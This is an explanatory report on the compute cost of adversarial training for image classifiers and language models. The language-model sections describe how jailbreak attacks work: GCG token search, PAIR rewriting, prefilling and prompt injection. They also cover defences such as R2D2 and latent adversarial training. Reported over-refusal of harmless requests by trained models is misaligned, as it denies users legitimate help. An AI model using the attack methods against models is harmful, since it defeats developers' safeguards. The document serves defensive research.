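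By 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much longer compute could drive such gains. They trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the number of attack steps, the training time and whether the network also trained on a million synthetic images.

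They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and found that it grew as FLOPs to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. Electricity use grew as FLOPs to the power 0.95, so the same increase in compute multiplies electricity use by about nine. They conclude that extra compute helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They trained no ordinary networks themselves and rely on earlier studies for that side of the comparison.

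Their curve probably understates how much compute can help, because their best network reached only 60.14%, well below the records of the time. When they followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%, and they could not explain the difference after carefully checking the code. They take this as a sign that the leading methods are sensitive to small details of the set-up.

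The supply of images may matter more. Most of the extra compute in these experiments went into larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same data, and no network had more than about a million images. The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect, although they fitted it to larger datasets that each network saw only once. For a million good synthetic images, the data term is about 0.3, while the parameter term, the only one a bigger network can reduce, is about 0.06 for the largest network here. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably faster with compute when they added synthetic data.

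### AdvXL and the billion-parameter classifier

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, increased the number of training images and model parameters together, using photographs instead of CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. Their method, AdvXL, saves compute by doing nearly all the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finishing with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks.

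Shrinking images helps because a vision transformer's compute depends on the number of patches. An image 112 pixels wide has a quarter as many patches as one 224 pixels wide, so each forward and backward pass takes about a quarter of the compute. In an ImageNet test with a base-size transformer, training on shrunken images lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% when the final stage used full-size images, and to 39.3% without that stage. Hiding random patches saved as much compute but lowered robust accuracy by 8 points.

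Weak attacks in the first stage did almost no harm. When the final stage used three attack steps, robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one step or three. When the final stage used only one step, robust accuracy fell to 50.6%.

These savings let Wang and colleagues train on web images, which have captions instead of class labels. A frozen text encoder turned the captions into training targets. The table gives compute relative to the first row and robust accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 4/255.

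| Vision transformer | Training images | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | Larger ImageNet, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | Larger ImageNet, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
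| Large | 400 million web images added | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion web images added | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On the original ImageNet, going from the large to the huge transformer more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. On the larger ImageNet, the same change added 2.2 points. With the large transformer and the same training length, using ten times as many different images added 1.4 points with no extra training compute.

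The biggest run trained a transformer with a little over a billion parameters. It first used 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, with two attack steps. It then used three attack steps on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels. More than 99% of the samples were at the lowest resolution. Clean accuracy was 83.9%.

Wang and colleagues tested this network with AutoAttack under three limits on how much an image could change. Its accuracy was 71.0% under the l∞ limit used in its training, which lets each colour value change by at most 4/255. It was 70.4% under an l2 limit, which restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, and 46.7% under an l1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes. These scores beat the previous bests by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points, even though the network never trained on l2 or l1 attacks. The best network in the ImageNet ranking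 that Bunzel analysed scores 62.12% under the l∞ limit, so that ranking does not include AdvXL.

The run took about 12 times the compute of the previous best ImageNet model. Using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. Wang and colleagues report 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, but this figure appears to leave out backward passes and to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Applying the counting rules used above for language models, with patches as tokens, gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is around twice the compute of the CIFAR-10 record and less than 0.5% of the compute used to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

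Robust accuracy was still rising at the end of these experiments, though the last increase was modest. The giant transformer used 60% more compute than the huge one and scored 1.2 points higher under the l∞ limit. That limit was half as large as the one for CIFAR-10, so the giant transformer's 71.0% is not comparable with the 74% there.

### Scale without adversarial training

Larger models might become more robust without any adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It found that ten times the parameters cut attack success by 13.4 percentage points on average, and ten times the data cut it by 3.2 points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59, so the figure for each factor includes some of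 the other factor's effect.

These results are mostly about ordinary models, since Zimmerli and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned only three networks, all of one modest size. Their attacks also differ from those above. They overlaid geometric patterns, pasted in objects, added noise and blur, or used artistic versions of the subject, without limiting the size of the change or having access to the model's gradients. A model that performs well on such images may still fail against a gradient-based attack such as PGD.

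In this kind of test, the choice of images mattered more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images, selected less carefully, were almost as robust. The three fine-tuned networks resisted new arrangements of the pattern but not new colours, which is the usual limit of training against a known attack.

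### The clean accuracy that robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without stating what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two for all 186 models on four RobustBench rankings. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points. The same-architecture column uses only the 90 models for which someone has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design.

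| Ranking | Below the best ordinary model | Below an ordinary model of the same architecture | Ten most robust models, below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ limit 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 limit 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ limit 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l∞ limit 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The same-architecture column gives the best estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the comparison with the best ordinary model also reflects differences in design and training data. The same-architecture figures are still approximate, since Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and model collections that used different training recipes. For CIFAR-100, these figures cover only ten models.

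The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below that year's best ordinary model. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, and the gap was under 14 points. AdvXL's giant transformer, at 83.9%, is about 7 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data. In the AdvXL experiments, clean and robust accuracy rose together as the models and datasets grew. However, ordinary models also improve with scale, and the experiments did not include ordinary versions of the largest networks for comparison.

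A difference of a few points in accuracy can still mean many more mistakes. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unattacked images, nearly 13 times the 0.5% that the best ordinary classifier gets wrong.

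## How is adversarial training done on language models, and can it be made cheaper?

Ten-step adversarial training of an image classifier takes only about eight times the compute of ordinary training, because projected gradient descent (PGD) can find a good attack in a few steps. Attacks on text take far more compute, since the attacker has to search for the right tokens. Researchers have tried to reduce the compute by reusing old attacks, or by attacking the model's internal representations instead of the text.

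### Why attacks on text take so much compute

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the attacker can calculate a gradient for those numbers. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token changes the numbers a lot, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps might work.

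In each iteration, GCG calculates one gradient, uses it to pick a few hundred promising single-token swaps, runs the model on each resulting text and keeps the best one. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used 500 iterations and 513,000 model evaluations to build a 20-token suffix against two models at once. That is 513 forward passes per model per iteration, 512 for the candidates and one for the gradient. They estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

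As before, a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass that stops at the input gradient takes 1 more, and an ordinary training step takes 3. One GCG iteration therefore takes 514 units. The table adds one ordinary weight update to each attack and treats every pass as processing a text of the same length.

| Attack on one training example | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training on the example |
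|---|---|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps on embeddings | 10 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Five GCG iterations | 2,565 | 5 | 858 |
| Full GCG attack, 500 iterations | 256,500 | 500 | about 86,000 |

Almost all of GCG's compute goes to testing candidates. This holds even in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which assumes only 128 candidates per iteration. Doubling the compute that paper assumes for the backward pass changes the total by only a few per cent, and by about 1% for large models.

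Text attacks also have no natural counterpart to the limit ε. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody checks a chatbot's input for subtle changes, so an attacker is limited mainly by compute. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) conclude that adversarial training restricts what a chatbot will write, whatever the input, rather than making it less sensitive to small changes, as it does for image networks.

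### From fixed prompts to R2D2

The approach that needs the least compute is to collect attacks before training starts. Jain and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of harmful prompts and got poor results. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had one language model write misleading arguments, for instance that 2 + 2 = 5. They then used reinforcement learning to train the company's PaLM 2 model to resist them. Each attack takes only a few sentences of generated text, with no token search. The trained model resisted more attacks but was not fully robust, and increasing the training set from 500 to 30,000 attacks barely changed its performance on unseen ones.

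Mazeika and colleagues put GCG inside the training loop. A full attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on one A100 processor, so attacking eight new examples before each of 500 updates would take more than 1,300 processor-hours. Their method, *Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense* (R2D2), instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Before each update, it picks eight at random and improves each with five GCG iterations against the current model. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The idea of reusing attacks comes from "free" adversarial training, which also carries perturbations over from one update to the next. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours.

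R2D2 minimises the sum of three losses. If x is the attacked prompt, t the harmful reply that the attack aims for and r a fixed refusal, the first two are

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −log p(r | x).

The away loss makes the harmful reply less likely, and the toward loss makes the refusal more likely. The third loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, and it keeps the model useful.

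Training the base version of Mistral 7B with R2D2 produced a model on which GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, the model scored 6.0, half a point below Mistral's instruction-tuned version.

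### Continuous attacks on embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues replace the token search with small changes to the embeddings. They add a vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt and use ten gradient steps to choose the vectors that make a harmful reply most likely. Each vector's size is limited to a fraction of the average embedding's length. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, but finding them takes little compute, and the multiplier on training compute returns to 7.7, the same as for ten-step PGD on images.

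They tested two training methods with this attack. The first, CAT, uses toward, away and ordinary-conversation losses, much as R2D2 does. It stops rewarding improvement on the toward and away losses beyond a set point, because models trained too far on the away loss stopped answering harmless requests. It also trains on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

The second, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. If y is the refusal, ŷ the harmful reply and δ the attack, it calculates

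h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ],

where p₀ is the frozen copy, and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The value h measures how far training has moved the model towards refusing. The loss pulls it to a fixed target, set by β, instead of rewarding ever stronger refusal.

Both methods compress the model's weights to four bits to save memory, and train only low-rank adapters. The table gives results for four models, plus the R2D2 model for comparison. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

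| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | None | 25% | 40% | 8.1 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.4 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.5 | 90% |
| Gemma, 2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.6 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 100% |
| Mistral, 7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.7 | 100% |
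| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.8 | 100% |
| Zephyr, 7B | None | 75% | 87.5% | 7.3 | 100% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.7 | 42.5% |

GCG became much less successful on every model. PAIR was harder to stop, and CAT had no effect on it for Phi-3-mini and little for Mistral. General ability fell only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where most of the trained models lost between half a point and four points. The drop was larger on MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10, where scores fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

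Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes at least 299 times as much compute as their continuous methods, CAPO and CAT. They counted 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their R2D2 count uses the settings in R2D2's public code, 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, but the HarmBench paper describes a run of 500 updates with eight attacks each. With 512 candidates per iteration, that run would need about 10.3 million passes, 19 times as many as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT. The continuous methods still take far less compute, but how much less depends heavily on how often R2D2 refreshes its attacks.

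Using one attack step instead of ten further reduces the computation needed for training, lowering the multiplier from 7.7 to 1.7. With one step, CAPO still cut GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 points, but Xhonneux and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and tested only against GCG. One-step training of image classifiers can collapse without warning, so a developer would also need to test a language model against stronger embedding attacks.

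### Latent adversarial training

*Latent adversarial training* attacks the model at a deeper point, by perturbing the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may activate the harmful behaviour itself rather than one particular wording that leads to it.

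In an earlier version by Stephen Casper and colleagues, the attack was untargeted, meaning it made the correct response less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues instead push the model towards a specific harmful reply. In their tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

For the jailbreak experiments, they used PGD to perturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. They combined this with embedding attacks and with refusal training, which uses toward and away losses on unattacked prompts. On Llama 3 8B, they also penalised any change in the model's replies to ordinary requests.

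| Llama 3 8B | GCG success | PAIR success | Prefilling success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in resistance to GCG and prefilling attacks, and it takes a ninth as much compute. The model became more resistant to PAIR only when training included attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the final model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

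They also ran R2D2 on Llama 2 7B, where it needed 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, while the latent method needed nine times as many. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many processor-hours as the latent method, probably in part because a processor can test many GCG candidates at once, while PGD steps have to run one after another. Pass counts can therefore exaggerate how much money or time a developer would save.

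### Refusals of harmless requests

The R2D2 version of Zephyr refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests, which Xhonneux and colleagues had written in the same blunt style as the harmful training prompts. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely, so it seems to have learned to refuse prompts for their style as well as their content.

Standard benchmarks can miss over-refusal. Developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message and the model's reply, and adversarial training may teach the model to refuse only when that formatting is present. On 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 version refused 308, and the CAT version refused 217. The CAT version had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests, so a small test of such requests can understate over-refusal.

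Over-refusal also varies between runs of the same method. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% before training and 96.2% with their latent method. The harmless requests also imitated the style of harmful ones. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss unusually worded refusals, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues checked each answer by hand.

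### A low-rank defence and a smaller model for the attack

Even latent adversarial training takes about seven times the compute of ordinary training on the same text. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce this by changing both the weight update and the attack. They tested the method only on classifiers built by adding a two-class output to a language model.

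For the weight update, they freeze the whole model and train a small correction at one layer. It changes an activation vector h into

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R and W are matrices with 64 rows. The correction can therefore alter h in only 64 directions, out of the thousands available. On average, it trains 0.0118% as many parameters as the model contains.

Earlier uses of this technique often corrected only the last token, where a classifier reads its answer. That fails against an attack on several tokens, because the attention layers carry information from the uncorrected tokens to the last one. In a test on the smallest model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time with one corrected token and 26% with 20. The number of directions also matters. On the largest model, GCG succeeded 94% of the time with 4 directions and 15% with 64.

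The attack's eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training. To reduce this compute, He and colleagues run the steps on a *surrogate*, a copy of the model without some of its neurons, and then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss, and remove the lowest-scoring quarter from the feed-forward layers.

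The results depend on which neurons are removed and how many. On the smallest model, removing the lowest-scoring quarter cut the compute per step by a fifth and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, and removing the lowest-scoring half raised it to 89%. In the last two cases, attacks found on the surrogate no longer worked well enough on the full model to train it.

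The table compares the method with full latent adversarial training on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. Compute is shown as a multiple of the compute used for ordinary training on the same text. The random-token attack tries up to 500 random suffixes.

| Model | Method | Compute | Clean accuracy | GCG success | Random-token success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
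| Llama 3.1, 8B | Latent training | 7.2 | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| | He and colleagues | 6.1 | 98% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | Latent training | 7.0 | 95% | 10% | 6% |
| | He and colleagues | 4.1 | 98% | 26% | 38% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | Latent training | 7.1 | 96% | 14% | 1% |
| | He and colleagues | 4.9 | 94% | 33% | 14% |

The method saves an average of 29.6% of the FLOPs per step, ranging from 16% on the largest model to 41% on the middle one. The compute reported for the 8-billion-parameter model matches the paper's formula only if the surrogate keeps all its neurons, so the surrogate may have saved no compute there. On the 3-billion-parameter model, part of the saving comes from attacking a later layer, which shortens each backward pass.

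In return, GCG succeeds two to seven times as often as it does against full latent training, though its success rate is still far below the 97 to 99% it reaches against undefended models. These tests ran GCG for only ten iterations of 128 candidates each, so an attacker who ran it longer would probably succeed more often.

Training so few parameters saves little compute because every pass still runs through nearly the whole model. It saves much more memory, since the software no longer stores gradients and optimiser data for every weight. Peak memory on the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 56.4 GB to 14.8 GB. He and colleagues expect the compute savings to carry over to models that generate text, but have not tested whether the robustness does.

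### Do these attacks protect against real text?

An attacker who can only type cannot enter an arbitrary embedding or change an activation. Training on such changes might therefore protect the model against attacks that such an attacker cannot carry out, while leaving it open to a long suffix or a clever role-play prompt.

The results from Xhonneux and colleagues are good evidence against this objection. Their models were not trained on any text attacks, yet became more resistant to GCG and, in most cases, to PAIR. The continuous attack was essential, because the same preference training without it changed GCG's success on Gemma by only 2.5 points. Among versions of Gemma trained with different settings, resistance to embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with resistance to GCG, but this comparison covers only a few versions of one small model.

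There is also some theory behind the transfer. Fu and Wang's *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against jailbreak prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

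He and colleagues found a case where the transfer largely failed. In PasswordMatch, a task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, GCG succeeded 88% of the time after full latent training, compared with 92% on the undefended model and 4% after R2D2, which trains on real token attacks. The attack added ten tokens, a much larger change to such a short input than to a film review. On the reviews, latent training had done better than R2D2 at all three model sizes, although compute limited R2D2 to four to seven rounds of attacks.

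*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has been asked to process. It gave each training example ten adjustable embeddings as its attack and tried six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B. Training against these continuous attacks left an attack success rate of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% after ordinary preference training on a fixed set of text attacks. The continuous attacks therefore added compute without improving security. However, the 1.8% rate left little room for improvement, and other settings might do better.

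A developer can also mix the two kinds of attack. MixAT, a method that Csaba Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds some token attacks to continuous training and takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. This should help where training on embedding attacks alone leaves a model vulnerable to other attacks, as it left Mistral vulnerable to PAIR.

The experiments with embedding and latent attacks described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to try models of 70 billion or more but lacked the compute, even with a method designed to need little of it.

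## Does adversarial training become more or less expensive as language models grow?

Adversarial training takes more compute for larger language models, but this compute grows more slowly than pretraining compute. The best available evidence for this pattern comes from text classifiers of up to a few billion parameters. Two papers analysed these data and reached conclusions that seem to conflict because they measure cost in different units.

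### Adversarial training across model sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models have similar architectures and were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a two-class classifier, and the resulting models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 family is more capable but covers a narrower range of sizes. The researchers adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

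The classifiers had six tasks. Four were detecting spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, and picking the more harmless of two conversations. The other two, checking whether two passwords match and finding the longer of two words, were artificial. Even the smallest model can do most of these tasks well. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which avoids arguments about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

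All three attacks appended tokens to the text. GCG and RandomToken, which tries random suffixes, each added ten. BEAST, which needed no gradients, added 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising suffixes at each step.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples with GCG, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from clean data. They raised the number of GCG iterations per example from 8 at the start to 64 by the end, because attacks with a fixed number of iterations almost stopped working in later rounds. As in R2D2, almost all the compute went to searching for attacks.

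On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the GCG attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

Increasing model size without adversarial training was a much less reliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early account of the project from the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes much of the variation to chance. Using a different random seed or a slightly earlier pretraining checkpoint could change robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than increasing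 it tenfold did.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no consistent relationship between size and robustness in three reward models, which score other models' answers. Attacks that inserted sentences worked better on the larger models, but the middle-sized model was generally the most robust.

### Fewer examples, more compute

Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given attack success rate. But each pass through a larger model takes more compute, so the larger models needed more compute overall. The researchers therefore describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient.

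Canale (2026) estimated the size of both effects from the project's public data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Canale registered the analysis code and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, which prevents choosing the method that gives the most striking answer. In this framework, the cost exponent a applies to the cost of bringing a model to a fixed safety target.

The main analysis used the spam task and eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. Canale counted all the compute, for both training and finding attacks, that it took to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack down to 10% or less. The success rate had to remain that low at the next checkpoint tested, and clean accuracy had to stay within two points of its starting value.

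All 16 runs met the target. The compute they needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.31.

These two exponents describe the same result. Compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N, so if the number of examples falls as N^−0.42, total compute should grow as about N × N^−0.42 = N^0.58, close to the measured exponent of 0.60.

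Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to the parameter count N. By the 6ND rule, it is 1.8 × 10¹² × N FLOPs. Adversarial training compute grows more slowly, as N^0.60, so as a share of pretraining compute it falls as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

Those shares amount to about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the smallest model and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for the largest. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would need under two minutes for the smallest model and about an hour for the largest.

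### One result, several yardsticks

The table uses Canale's exponents to show how the cost of reaching the same target would change if a developer replaced a model with one that has ten times as many parameters.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Cost relative to the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 10^−0.42 | 0.4 times |
| Total compute | 10^0.60 | 4 times |
| Share of pretraining compute, if both models pretrain on the same data | 4 / 10 | 0.4 times |
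| Share of pretraining compute, if the larger model pretrains on ten times the data | 4 / 100 | 0.04 times |

Given the uncertainty in the exponent, total compute could increase anywhere from 2.6 to 6 times. Howe and colleagues call larger models less compute-efficient because total compute rises, while Canale concludes that "scaling helps" because that total falls as a share of pretraining compute. Both are right, so whether the defence becomes more expensive as models grow depends on which of these measures a developer uses.

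In Canale's framework, if the available budget grows as N^β, adversarial training takes a smaller share of it as models grow when a is below β, and a larger share when a is above β. β is 1 for Pythia's pretraining budget and 2 when pretraining data grows in proportion to model size. For an organisation with a fixed budget, β is 0, so even an exponent of 0.60 means that adversarial training takes a larger share of the budget as models grow.

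The number of examples matters most when people write the attacks. A tester's wage doesn't depend on model size, so needing fewer attacks saves money. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* suggests that the advantage of larger models would be greatest in this case, but its experiments used automated attacks, and human-written ones might not show the same trend.

A defence's share of pretraining compute can also fall simply because pretraining uses more compute. Howe and colleagues estimate that the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 10.5 to 18 trillion tokens, 35 to 60 times as many as Pythia. Adversarial training took roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ of Qwen2.5's pretraining compute, compared with 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of Pythia's. Much of this difference comes from the extra pretraining.

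### How reliable is the exponent?

Canale repeated the analysis on three other tasks. The smallest model was not accurate enough on two of them to include.

| Task | Model sizes | Cost exponent | 95% interval | Compute for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
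| Longer word | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

All four exponents are below 1, but Canale's rule for declaring that scaling helps was stricter. It required the whole interval, widened to allow for eight analyses at once, to lie below 0.9. The spam task passed with an upper limit of 0.89, and the longer-word task failed with 0.93.

The spam estimate changed little when Canale varied the analysis. Changing the target to 5% or 20% attack success gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47. Testing against weaker versions of GCG gave 0.50, and leaving out one model size at a time gave 0.55 to 0.66.

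The main weakness of the study by Howe and colleagues is that the training schedule changed with model size. They wanted to spend similar compute on every model, so they planned 60 rounds for the smallest and five for the largest. The number of GCG iterations per attack rose steadily over the planned rounds, so by round five it was about 13 on the 60-round schedule and 64 on the five-round schedule.

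Larger models may therefore have needed fewer rounds partly because each round used stronger attacks. Canale thinks the slower schedule probably inflated the cost for small models, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a schedule and gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to test this explanation. A fair test would train models of every size the same way.

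The exponent could also rise at larger sizes. Suppose a defence has to fix two kinds of failure that take the same compute to fix at 1 billion parameters, but the compute grows as N^0.5 for one and N^1.2 for the other. The exponent for the total would be 0.72 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.98 between 1 and 10 billion, and 1.14 between 10 and 100 billion, because the faster-growing part makes up more of the total as models grow. A fit to small models would miss this rise.

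Canale proves that any sum of power laws with different exponents behaves this way. The spam data bend slightly in this direction, but the bend could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

A separate pilot by Canale gives more reason for caution. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, without adversarial training, to stop choosing false answers and to stop expressing risky dispositions, such as a wish for power. Across all sizes, the cost exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky dispositions, but among models of 7 billion parameters or more, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59. The pilot also tested a planted backdoor, which was much easier to remove when the defender knew the trigger.

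The compute figures are less likely to apply to chatbots than the trend is. Each classifier answered one kind of yes-or-no question and was trained against one kind of attack. A chatbot has to handle many kinds of harmful request and many kinds of attack, so we can't use the 0.03% figure to estimate how much compute a full defence would need.

### Attacks the model did not train on

Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG protected models of every size when the attacker switched to BEAST, a weaker attack. The protection also held when they doubled the number of GCG iterations from the 64 used in the final rounds of training to 128.

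Adversarial training protected models less well when the attack moved to another part of the text. During training, the adversarial tokens always came at the end. When the researchers inserted them 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

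Training against RandomToken, a weak attack, gave much less protection. It cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models benefited less. The earlier *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported instead that only larger models gained protection against GCG from this training. Its test used 10 iterations of GCG and the later one used 128, which may explain the difference.

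In Canale's reanalysis, no model of any size reached the target of 10% attack success against GCG after RandomToken training. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. None of the amounts of training tested was enough, so there is no cost exponent to report. A developer who trains on weak attacks to save compute could therefore still be unable to meet the target.

### Attackers with more compute

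Attackers can also use more compute, so a defence that improves with scale may still fall behind. Howe and colleagues measured this by finding how much compute GCG needed per input to succeed 2% of the time, after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the defender's compute and A is the attacker's, the relationship is roughly

A ∝ D^s,

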